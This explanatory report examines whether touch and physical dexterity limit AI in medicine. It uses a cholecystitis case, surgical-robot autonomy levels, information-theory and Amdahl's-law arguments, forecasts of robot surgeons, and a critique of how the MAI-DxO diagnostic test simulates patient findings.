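# Sensing and Robotic Limits on AI in Medicine: Touch, Physical Action and the Evidence on Surgical Robots

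## Sensing, reasoning and acting in clinical work

Clinical work combines sensing, reasoning and acting. Sensing means collecting findings from a patient's body by eye, ear, hand or instrument. Reasoning turns those findings into a diagnosis and a plan. Acting covers every physical task staff perform on the patient, from drawing blood to removing an organ.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced furthest in reasoning, and systems now match or beat physicians on many tests of diagnosis. Those tests usually supply the findings as text, images or an acted scene. In practice, even a system that reasoned perfectly could fall short if it could not collect the findings a case depends on (a sensing limit) or reliably carry out the physical tasks that treatment requires (an action limit).

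### One patient, from history to aftercare

Suppose a 50-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pain under her right ribs that began the previous evening. One likely cause is acute cholecystitis, inflammation of the gallbladder that usually starts when a gallstone blocks the duct draining it.

The physician first takes the patient's history, asking when the pain started, whether she has vomited and whether she can eat. This step combines sensing and reasoning, because the physician gathers information through conversation and uses each answer to choose the next question. It is the easiest step to hand to a system that works in text.

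The physical examination comes next, and it is sensing by hand. Pressing or feeling the body to examine it is called palpation. To look for Murphy's sign, the physician presses deep below the right ribs and asks the patient to breathe in. An inflamed gallbladder then meets the examiner's hand, and the pain can stop the breath short, according to RCEMLearning's *Examination*, a teaching page for emergency physicians. According to the 1903 account in *Murphy’s sign*, John B. Murphy stood behind the seated patient and hooked his fingers up under the ribs.

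The sign depends only partly on touch. The examiner presses with the fingers, but the finding is a catch in the patient's breath, which a camera or a microphone could pick up. A machine would need to press a person in pain in the right place and to the right depth, but it might not need a very fine sense of touch to do so. Feeling for a mass is different, because the fingers themselves detect the mass.

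No single finding settles the diagnosis of cholecystitis. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* (Pisano, Allievi and colleagues, 2020) cite a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which Murphy's sign had a positive likelihood ratio of 2.8, meaning that the sign was 2.8 times as probable in people with cholecystitis as in people without it. For a patient with a one-in-three chance of having the disease, a positive sign raises that chance to about 58%. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 8.6, so the data do not rule out that the sign has no diagnostic value. In a study of more than 1,300 patients, combining history, examination and laboratory results gave a ratio of 25.7, which would raise the same one-in-three chance to about 93%.

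Tests add more sensing and some physical action. A nurse draws blood, and a laboratory measures white cells and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. A sonographer moves an ultrasound probe over the abdomen to look for stones, a thickened gallbladder wall and surrounding fluid. The sonographer also repeats Murphy's test by pressing the probe directly over the gallbladder. *Accuracy of ultrasonography in the diagnosis of acute calculous cholecystitis* cites a study in which this version detected 92% of cases. For the ordinary bedside version, *Early Management of Severe Biliary Infection* gives 20%. The figures come from different studies, so the gap is only suggestive, but one obvious reason for it is that the probe lets the examiner see what lies under the pressure.

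The formal criteria for diagnosing cholecystitis include findings made by touch but do not strictly require them. *Risk factors for post-ERCP cholecystitis* describes the 2018 Tokyo guidelines, which require one local sign, one general sign of inflammation such as fever, and a characteristic imaging finding for a definite diagnosis. Murphy's sign, which a clinician finds by touch, counts as a local sign, but so does pain in the right upper abdomen, which the patient can report in words.

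Deciding on treatment is nearly all reasoning. Pisano and colleagues recommend keyhole removal of the gallbladder as the first choice, unless the patient is in septic shock or cannot safely have an anaesthetic. The team also has to estimate the chance that a stone has slipped into the main bile duct, based on the bilirubin in her blood and the width of the duct on ultrasound. A person or system with her complete chart could do this reasoning without being in the room.

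During gallbladder removal, sensing, reasoning and acting alternate from second to second. The surgeon must cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and spare the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver and runs close by. Before cutting, the surgeon clears the triangle between the two ducts and the liver, and frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, until it is clear which structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. They adopted it in the 1990s to prevent one of the operation's most feared errors, injury from misreading the anatomy by eye, which is more a failure of perception than of dexterity.

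According to *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury*, surgeons obtain the complete view easily in only half of cases. When inflammation hides the anatomy, they can leave part of the gallbladder in place. Bile duct injuries of all kinds occur in about 0.4% of planned keyhole gallbladder removals and 0.8% of emergency ones.

Patients often go home within 24 hours and return for a check three to four weeks later, as *Implementation of a Hot Gallbladder Service at a District General Hospital* describes. *Hepato-pancreato-biliary emergencies for the acute care surgeon* reports that surgeons miss most bile duct injuries during the operation, and that the patients come back with nausea, vomiting and abdominal discomfort. Someone then has to examine the abdomen again, order scans and perhaps operate a second time.

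### What touch consists of

Touch is several senses. Receptors in the skin respond to contact, pressure and the first slip of an object from the grip. *Selectivity and Longevity of Peripheral-Nerve and Machine Interfaces* gives a density of about 241 touch units per square centimetre at the fingertip, compared with 58 in the palm. Other receptors respond to temperature. People sense force partly through the skin and partly through the muscles and tendons, which also provide proprioception, the sense of where one's hand is and how it is moving. Children who lack PIEZO2, a protein that nerves use to detect mechanical force, have to look at their fingers to find them when they reach for something, according to Science News' *Discovering how we sense temperature and touch*.

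Stiffness is harder to account for, and it is important in medicine because diseased tissue is often firmer or softer than its surroundings. It is the ratio *k = F/d*, where *F* is the force on a material and *d* is how far the material gives way in the direction of that force. Humans have no receptor for this ratio (Ujitoko and Kawabe, 2022, *Perceptual judgments for the softness of materials under indentation*), so the brain has to work it out from other signals.

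Xu, Wang and Gerling (2021), in *An elasticity-curvature illusion decouples cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in active exploration*, separated signals from the skin from the sense of finger position and movement. They used a computer model of the fingertip to design three silicone balls that would deform the skin almost identically. One was soft, with a radius of 4 mm, and the other two were much stiffer, with radii of 6 and 8 mm. Ten volunteers first held a finger still while a machine pushed the balls into it at a constant rate. They told the balls apart 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they pressed the balls themselves, they were right 84% of the time.

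Skin contact was nearly the same in both conditions, but pressing also let the volunteers sense how far the finger had travelled for a given force. Timing could replace some of that information. When the finger stayed still and the machine pressed the soft ball more slowly than the stiff ones, accuracy rose to 77%. The experiment was small and tested only one finger, but it suggests that a robot with excellent artificial skin and no record of its own movement could confuse a small soft lump with a larger hard one.

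People also generally have to act on an object to feel its other properties properly. They press to judge hardness, rub sideways to judge texture and rest a hand on the surface to judge temperature. The psychologists Lederman and Klatzky catalogued these habits, and *Haptic Object Recognition*, published by Oxford University Press, summarises them.

People can judge softness partly by sight. Ujitoko and Kawabe showed volunteers videos of a rod pressing into blocks of three materials, at five speeds and to five depths. The volunteers rated the softer materials as softer. But the depth of the push affected their ratings more than twice as strongly as the material did, so the same block looked softer when the rod went deeper. A surgeon watching tissue deform on a screen has the same cue, and presumably the same bias unless they know how hard the instrument is pushing.

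Tactile sensing gives a machine information about tissue by measuring contact at a surface, such as pressure, shear, vibration or texture. Force feedback instead relays the forces at a robot's instrument tip to the surgeon's hands through the controls.

A surgical robot can measure force without providing force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel that force through the controls. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (Knudsen, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot for operations through the mouth whose instrument tips measure forces of up to 15 newtons. The console displays the force, but the surgeon does not feel it. The paper also describes a fabric device, worn by the operator, that vibrates more strongly for stiffer tissue. This is haptic feedback, the broader term for any signal to the operator's sense of touch, but it is not force feedback.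 A robot that operated by itself would not need force feedback, since no surgeon's hands would be on the controls, but it might badly need the force measurements.

### Open, keyhole and robot-assisted surgery

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a cut large enough for the hands and can feel for structures under the surface. In keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, the surgeon works through small incisions with a camera and long, rigid instruments. The surgeon can then feel tissue only through the instruments, and friction and leverage blur the sensation.

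Robot-assisted surgery uses the same kind of small incision, but the surgeon does not hold the instruments. The most widely used system is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the view from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. The system passes each movement to instruments on robotic arms, which staff have docked at the patient's side. Each instrument bends near its tip like a small wrist. The surgeon controls the robot's every movement, an arrangement engineers call teleoperation.

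With a robot, the surgeon gains instruments that bend inside the body, movements free of hand tremor, and a better view with more sense of depth. *Role of haptic feedback technologies and novel engineering developments for surgical training* (Laga Boul-Atarass, Rubio Manzanares Dorado and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of haptic feedback, or sense of touch, the main limitation of surgical robots, although some recent instruments do measure force. Without this feedback, inexperienced operators tend to press too hard. Experienced surgeons learn to judge tension from how tissue stretches and moves, and in some studies of keyhole training they performed about as well without haptic feedback as with it.

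A surgeon with a hand in the abdomen of the woman with the inflamed gallbladder could pinch a duct and feel for a stone, but a surgeon at a console would have to find it by eye or by scan. It is not obvious that this harms patients. *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* finds insufficient evidence that switching from keyhole to open surgery in difficult cases, which lets surgeons use their fingers again, reduces bile duct injuries. But surgeons tend to switch in the worst cases, so this is a poor test of how much touch helps.

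### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a procedure a robot decides and performs without a person. The usual scale runs from 0 to 5 and originated with self-driving cars. The names below for levels 1 to 5 and the commercial examples come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). The examples for levels 4 and 5 come from Knudsen and colleagues.

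| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything with hand-held tools | Open or ordinary keyhole surgery |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control of the robot | The da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a preset task that the surgeon has chosen | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
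| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs most or all of a procedure with minimal human input | An experimental robot that joined two ends of bowel, for that one task only |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot makes every decision | An imagined robot that removes a gallbladder in an emergency during a space flight |

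Dental implant robots show the difference between level 1 and level 2. In the level 1 systems described in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the dentist holds the drill, and the robot arm steadies it and restricts where it can go. In level 2 systems, the arm drills the planned hole itself while the dentist supervises.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With a da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four. With TSolution One, software generates the plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot cuts, and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

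Teleoperated surgical robots are therefore at level 1, where Lee and colleagues also placed most of the robots cleared for sale in the United States. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes surgical robots as almost entirely dependent on a human operator in real time.

Authors sometimes grade the same machine differently. Knudsen and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, one step above Lee's grade for bone milling, and they regard the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name". Their examples are fair, but they show a weakness of the scale, which grades how independently a machine works and not how difficult its task is. Bone is rigid, and a surgeon can scan it and register its position before the robot starts. A pacemaker detects an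 electrical signal and responds with a pulse. Neither machine has to find a duct in swollen tissue that shifts whenever an instrument pulls on it.

### From phantom to patient

Before using robots on patients, researchers usually develop them on substitutes. After computer simulation, the simplest physical substitute is a phantom, which is artificial tissue such as a silicone pad. Its maker can choose its stiffness and produce nearly identical copies. Ex vivo work uses tissue removed from a body, often an animal organ, which stretches and tears like living tissue but does not bleed or breathe. In vivo work takes place in a living animal or person, so it is worth checking which one a researcher means.

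A good result at one stage of testing can disappear at the next. Nelson and colleagues explain that soft tissue is difficult for robots because it deforms under the instrument, its resistance depends on how fast the instrument moves, and many steps, especially cuts, cannot be undone. Robots have carried out parts of a gallbladder removal ex vivo, and have held tissue aside and packed gauze in vivo. Nelson and colleagues call current control programs fragile because they tend to fail when a procedure differs from those used in training.

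### Helping surgeons and replacing their hands

The word "robot" makes it easy to confuse two questions: whether patients do better when their surgeon operates through a robot, and whether a robot can operate by itself. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* complains that teleoperated systems are high-tech motion repeaters and should never have been called robots. Since 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices".

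To find out whether robots help surgeons, researchers compare patients after robot-assisted, keyhole and open operations. If the robot group recovers faster, that supports the use of wristed instruments and a steady camera. But because a human surgeon controls the movements in every group, the results don't show whether a robot could operate alone, whichever group does better. Testing whether robots can replace surgeons' hands requires experiments in which the machine moves by itself, and most of those are still at an early stage.

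Surgeons at a console routinely remove gallbladders and prostates with little or no sense of touch, so a good deal of surgery can be done by sight, at least when an experienced human interprets the picture.

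## Theoretical arguments for and against a physical limit on medical AI

Physicians who expect medical AI to meet a physical limit usually argue that a program cannot smell a patient's breath or feel a lump. Roboticists who expect a limit usually cite dexterity, because robots are still clumsy with most objects. The two limits rest on different reasoning, so a good argument against one may not refute the other.

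### Information the program never receives

The mathematical basis of the case for a sensing limit is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that processing recorded data cannot add to the information the data contain about a patient's disease.

In symbols, let *D* be the patient's true condition, *X* everything on record about the patient, and *Y* whatever a program computes from *X*, such as a diagnosis. The mutual information *I(D; X)* measures, in bits, how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *D*. It equals *H(D) − H(D | X)*, the uncertainty before anyone reads the record minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The inequality is then

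*I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; X)*

It holds whenever *Y* depends on the patient only through *X*. The proof counts the information in *X* and *Y* together in two ways, which must agree:

*I(D; X) + I(D; Y | X) = I(D; Y) + I(D; X | Y)*

The program made *Y* from *X* alone, so *Y* adds no information about *D* once *X* is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I(D; Y)* cannot exceed *I(D; X)*. This limit still holds if the program is trained on millions of other patients, because training improves how it interprets the record but supplies no facts about this patient that the record lacks.

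If a record leaves the chance of a disease at exactly 50%, the best possible program using only that record will be right half the time. Among patients with such records, an examiner might feel a certain sign in 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it. A program told whether the sign is present can be right 80% of the time, and the finding removes about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty. If a scan had already settled the diagnosis, the same finding would add nothing. In general, the information lost without touch is *I(D; T | X)*, the information about the disease *D* that the touch findings *T* add to the record *X*.

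The theorem therefore does not determine the size of the limit, which depends on what else is in the record. Only studies of patients can measure it. The same limit applies to a physician who reads the chart without seeing the patient. A system can also add to *X* by asking another question or ordering a blood test.

### The clinicians' version

Yang and Liu (2026), endocrinologists at a Shanghai hospital, make a similar argument from clinical experience in *The Warmth of Medicine*. They accept that AI has matched or beaten clinicians at taking histories and reasoning about diagnoses in controlled, mostly text-based tests. But they hold that algorithms "cannot yet substitute for embodied human presence" at the bedside, where a physician notices heavy sweat on the forehead, cold hands, a trembling voice or a firm mass under the fingers. However, a camera could detect the sweat and a microphone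 the tremor. Only the cold hands and the mass clearly require contact, and a thermometer could measure the temperature of the hands.

Stanford Medicine 25, a group founded by the physician and writer Abraham Verghese, promotes bedside examination. Its article *In the Age of AI, Bedside Physical Exam Skills Matter More* (Paulsen, 2026) quotes the cardiologist Jason Ryan: "When exam inputs are wrong, downstream decisions are corrupted." Ryan's examples are a physician who reports clear lungs after missing faint crackles, and one who records nothing worrying in the abdomen of a patient with early appendicitis. A false finding may mislead a program more than a missing one, which at least leaves the question open.

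Verghese has evidence that such false records are common. Garvey reports in *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician's caring touch* that Verghese took part in a study that collected physicians' accounts of oversights in the physical examination. Most of the errors arose because nobody had examined the patient, yet the electronic chart often looked complete, with every drop-down box filled. People who were physically able to gather the missing information had failed to do so, so an AI system that got someone to the bedside to check might do more good than one with excellent artificial skin.

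Verghese's other argument is that the physical examination is a ritual that builds trust. After an operation, he says, a physician should examine the abdomen partly "because the patient expects it", and a clear scan does not have the same effect. Even with complete information about the abdomen, a machine could fail to build that trust. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether patients trust and follow advice less when nobody has touched them.

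John Ferguson, a cosmetic surgeon who also builds AI systems for medical education, makes the boldest claim. In *The sensing gap* (2026), he calls the problem "fundamental and unfixable". He describes a woman who told ChatGPT that she was very thirsty, tired and urinating often. ChatGPT attributed her symptoms to dehydration and stress. Three days later she reached an emergency department with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ferguson argues that a physician would have noticed the fruity smell of her breath, her deep, fast breathing and her confusion.

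The case supports a physical limit less strongly than it seems to, because she had those signs on the day she arrived and may not have had them three days earlier. Thirst, frequent urination and tiredness are textbook symptoms of untreated diabetes, while dehydration by itself tends to make people urinate less. Better reasoning from her typed words alone should therefore have led to a blood sugar test. The case also does not show that the limit is "unfixable". Ferguson himself writes that AI needs sensors, and engineers can add those.

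A fair test of the sensing limit would give one AI system the records of unselected patients twice, once with the findings made by touch and once without. Both versions would include the usual scans and blood tests. If the system's accuracy barely changed, *I(D; T | X)* would be close to zero for those patients, and the limit would matter little in practice.

### Why hands may be harder than diagnosis

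In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that getting a computer to play draughts like an adult was easier than getting it to perceive and move like a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much newer. People perceive and move without noticing the work involved. A programmer can write down the rules of chess but not how to pick up a wet glass, because nobody has conscious access to the method.

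Applied to medicine, Moravec's paradox suggests that machines will master diagnosis well before nursing or surgery, which fits what has happened so far. But the paradox describes a pattern rather than a law, and it gives no dates. Part of it no longer holds, because Moravec counted perception among the hard skills and computers now recognise speech and images well. The evolutionary explanation also fits surgery only loosely. Humans did not evolve to stitch bowel, and surgeons need years to learn how, although they build on a grip and a sense of touch that they were born with.

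One could say the paradox no longer holds if robots handled unfamiliar physical chores as reliably as language models handle unfamiliar written tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen test tasks that an eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

### Brooks on touch data

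Rodney Brooks led a group that built humanoid robots at MIT, and his products include the Roomba. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) gives a more specific reason for expecting robot hands to lag. Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people at work. They are counting on end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to turn raw input into the desired output with few human-designed steps in between. That approach transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models.

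Brooks replies that the input was not really raw in any of these cases. Speech systems cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed. Image systems used networks whose layout copies parts of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People had already spent decades or centuries working out how to record sound, images and language so that someone elsewhere could understand them. There is no such tradition for touch, and no standard way to capture, store or replay it.

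Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on this missing signal. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing, because most learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

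Brooks calls the idea of robots matching human handwork within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and he puts the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. He discloses a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

The match video gives Brooks's argument only limited support, because the woman did light the match. She could also still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. One reader objected in the essay's comments that someone who loses a sense she has always relied on will struggle, but a machine might learn the same task from other signals. Brooks replied that he does not object to other sensors, only to training from ordinary cameras alone. Another reader cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that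 she could not reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking, which factory workers and nurses do all the time.

Brooks's argument is strong for bedside care but much weaker for robotic keyhole surgery. As in the bag example, a nurse turning a frail patient or a physician feeling for a mass gets information by contact that no video contains. A surgeon at a console already works mainly from a camera image, so a recording of the image and the hand controls captures most of the information the surgeon had. A robot that learned from ordinary video alone and then handled new objects as well as people do would refute the argument.

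### How much faster care becomes when reasoning is instant

Even if AI never moves a hand, it could still speed up care, and a formula from computing gives the ceiling. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as that part's share of the total time. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

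*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning takes 30% of the time in a care pathway. A ten-hour pathway then has three hours of reasoning and seven hours of everything else, such as drawing blood, scanning and operating. If reasoning becomes instant, *p/s* drops to zero and the pathway still takes seven hours, a speed-up of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Making reasoning ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.37, which is almost all of that benefit. A speed-up beyond 1.43 requires shortening the physical steps. With instant reasoning, halving them would double the speed-up to 2.86.

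The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the assumption that the rest of the pathway stays the same is questionable. Better reasoning could shorten the physical part by removing a needless scan or preventing a second operation, or lengthen it by finding more to investigate. The formula also covers only one patient's elapsed time, not the quality of care or the number of patients a hospital can treat. Physicians who spent less time at the computer could see more people, even if each operation took as long as before. If a hospital automated its diagnostic reasoning and its pathways shortened by clearly more than the share of time that reasoning had taken, the assumption would be wrong for that hospital.

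### Borrowed hands, eyes and data

The simplest reply to the sensing limit is that an AI system can order a scan or a blood test, or ask a nurse to press on the abdomen and report what happens, so it does not need hands of its own. For the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, that could mean an ultrasound scan instead of a hand under the ribs. For Ferguson's patient, a drop of blood on a test strip was enough without anyone smelling her breath.

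This reply works for many diagnoses, but somebody still has to draw the blood or hold the probe, so the physical work passes to a person and remains in Amdahl's 70%. Ryan's warning also applies, because a helper who examines badly gives the system false findings. Paulsen cites Francisco Torres, a physician in physical medicine, who argues that examination is free, is immediately available and can catch abnormalities that imaging misses. The reply would fail if an AI system with every ordinary test and a competent helper kept making errors in cases where an experienced examiner would have found the answer by touch.

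A second reply is that vision can substitute for touch. A robot could learn the visual cues that people already use to judge softness and tension, and it might judge them more precisely because it can also record how far its instrument has moved. But vision doesn't help when nothing visible changes, as with a hard nodule deep inside an organ whose surface looks normal. To find out where vision stops being enough, researchers could train two otherwise identical robots, one with only cameras and one that also measures force. If the camera-only robot consistently tore much more tissue, that would be evidence against the claim that vision can substitute for touch.

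A third reply is that robot learning will improve with data and computing power, as language models did. Those models became fluent without seeing or touching anything that words refer to, and Brooks admits that the results astonished him. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now* reports a similar expectation from Michael Yip, a roboticist at the university. He thinks the use of humanoid robots in industry will lead to stronger foundation models, which are large networks that developers can adapt to many tasks, and that surgical humanoids will improve along with them, though not in the near future.

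The analogy with language models is weak in one respect, because their training text already existed in vast amounts and there is no comparable store of skilled hand movements. Mistakes are also more serious, since a robot cannot undo a cut and small errors can compound over a long procedure. Teleoperated surgery might partly relieve the data shortage, because every operation could produce a video and a record of the surgeon's movements. The scaling argument can at least be tested. If success on unfamiliar operations levelled off far below a surgeon's reliability after several tenfold increases in data, more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

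### The teleoperation argument

Teleoperation supports a clearer inference than any of these analogies. Robotic surgery needs adequate sensors, machinery and control. When a surgeon completes a task through a robot that gives no sense of touch, the camera image and the machinery must have been good enough for that task. If a computer program then fails at the same task on the same robot, the fault must lie in how it interprets the image and chooses movements, not in the hardware or the lack of touch.

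Every routine gallbladder removal on a da Vinci without force feedback is an example. A recent experiment extends the argument about hardware to a much cruder machine. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a senior surgeon removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by teleoperating a Unitree G1, an inexpensive general-purpose humanoid robot that held keyhole instruments with bending tips.

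When the researchers had the humanoid robot trace circles 80 mm across, the instrument tip strayed from the path by about 10 mm on average, while clinical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. The robot followed the operator's hand with a delay of 156 milliseconds, slightly above the 150 that surgical roboticists consider desirable. In a bench test, 13 surgeons took an average of 118 seconds to move pegs across a board with a da Vinci robot, 560 seconds with the humanoid and 878 seconds holding the bending instruments themselves.

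Even so, the surgeon finished both operations without switching to another method. Active time at the console was 56 minutes for the first pig and 32 for the second. The second pig had slight bleeding and a small bile leak, which the team controlled. The robot drew circles inaccurately but could still clear the tissue around a bile duct, probably because the surgeon could watch the instrument tip and correct it.

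However, people did some of the work. They placed the clips on the duct and artery with ordinary instruments, because no clip applier fitted the robot, and a human assistant handled the camera and held tissue aside most of the time. The team also had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. The experiment therefore shows only that the hardware was good enough for dissection with skilled people standing by.

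The inference applies only to the task in question. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026) reports that teleoperated humanoids have carried out physical examinations on mannequins, but this does not show that the operator could have felt a tumour. Even when an operation succeeds without touch, touch might have made it safer. The surgeon also relies on a lifetime of handling things when interpreting the screen. Someone who has felt thousands of tissues may recognise stiffness in an image where a program trained only on images detects only a shape. Touch could therefore still be important for learning a task that can be done without it.

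To overturn the argument for a particular task, researchers would have to show that skilled surgeons fail at it without force feedback but succeed on the same robot once engineers restore the feedback.

### Forecasts of robot surgeons

In surveys, AI researchers have predicted that robot surgeons are decades away, but those surveys are now old. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to outperform humans at "working as a surgeon (by 2053)".

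*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest later survey, of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. A subset were asked when the occupation of surgeon would become "fully automatable", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, which sets aside approval and liability. The forecast was earlier than in a 2022 survey (by about six years among respondents who named a year for a given probability) but still later than in 2016.

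The answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, yet they gave a later date for the automation of surgeons, although a surgeon's job consists of tasks. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked about every task, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put even odds 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put them 17 years away. The respondents were experts in AI with no special knowledge of surgery, and they answered before most of the recent progress. The surveys are a reasonable record of what AI researchers thought in 2023, but a poor guide to when surgeons will be automated.

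Elon Musk expects robot surgeons far sooner. In an interview on November 14, 2025, he said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would have a "level of precision that is frankly superhuman" and be able to perform "any medical procedure", according to *Tesla robot will perform 'superhuman' surgeries, Elon Musk says* in Becker's Physician Leadership. In a podcast released on January 6, 2026, the physician and engineer Peter Diamandis asked him when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "three years at scale" and predicted "more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are all surgeons on Earth".

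The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* quotes a reply to Musk's claim from Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University: "That claim is not credible." Caplan argued that patients vary too much for accurate programming and that comparing outcomes would take years. His first reason assumes that people program robots by hand, but most of this research no longer works that way. His point about comparing outcomes is stronger. He added that robots still cannot drive taxis safely through cities, but driverless taxis already carry passengers, with people monitoring them remotely. The Independent also reports that Musk suggested in 2022 that production models of Optimus might be available the next year, and in 2024 said they would go on sale in 2026.

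Surgeons have not ruled out being replaced by robots, but they are cautious about when it might happen. Cortigiano (2026) reports on a panel of three surgeons in *How soon until AI physically replaces surgeons?* and writes that robots already complete some steps of certain procedures and will gradually take over more, but that replacement is "still a long way" off. Liang and colleagues, whose team includes surgeons, mention the publicity around "superhuman surgeries" and write that no humanoid has yet shown the stability, precision and safety that clinical surgery requires. A surgeon controlled their own robot throughout.

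Musk's deadline is January 2029. To meet it, Optimus would have to beat leading surgeons across many kinds of operation, in comparisons that follow patients long enough to catch late complications. If follow-up takes even a year, the operations would have to be done by the end of 2027.

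## Tests of diagnostic AI and where its findings come from

A diagnostic system can work from given findings, which somebody else has already made and recorded as words, numbers or an image, such as a chart note that the abdomen is tender. It can also work from collected findings, which the system itself obtains from the patient by asking a question, watching through a camera or taking a measurement.

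When a system reads "Murphy's sign positive" in the chart of the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, a clinician has already done the physical examination. Many recent tests let the system choose which findings to ask for, and choosing well is an important part of diagnosis. But in most of these tests, a clinician at the original hospital collected the findings, sometimes years earlier. High scores are therefore good evidence about reasoning but hardly any about the sensing limit.

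### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

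MAI-DxO prompts an existing language model to play a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. After each round of debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

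The hard cases are 304 real ones that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as teaching exercises. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned each one into a simulated encounter for the test they introduced in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each encounter begins with two or three sentences about the patient. All other information has to come from a second language model, the Gatekeeper, which has the entire case file, including the final diagnosis.

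Suppose MAI-DxO queries the Gatekeeper on whether the spleen feels enlarged. If the treating physicians felt for the spleen and the published case includes the result, the Gatekeeper returns that result in clinical language. Its instructions forbid it to interpret findings or volunteer hints. If the case file does not mention the spleen, the Gatekeeper generates a finding that fits the rest of the case and does not label it as invented.

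At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when information was missing. The researchers found that this reply showed which questions departed from the original case and discouraged other reasonable lines of enquiry. To check the new arrangement, a panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

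Nobody examines a patient in this process, and Nori and colleagues liken the task to "reviewing a medical record". The invented findings may also point to the disease more reliably than a real examination would, because the Gatekeeper that makes them up has access to the diagnosis. A real examiner can miss an enlarged spleen, and pressing under the ribs misses many inflamed gallbladders. The data-processing inequality does not rule out this extra reliability, because an invented finding depends on the diagnosis as well as on the patient's record. The reviewers looked for clues that gave the diagnosis away, but a finding could pass that check and still fit the disease more neatly than a real one would.

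The simulation also makes physical examination unrealistically cheap. Its scoring charges $300 for a physician visit, however many questions and examination findings the visit includes. A system can therefore request a complete examination at no extra cost, and there is no risk that a hurried or inexperienced examiner will do it badly.

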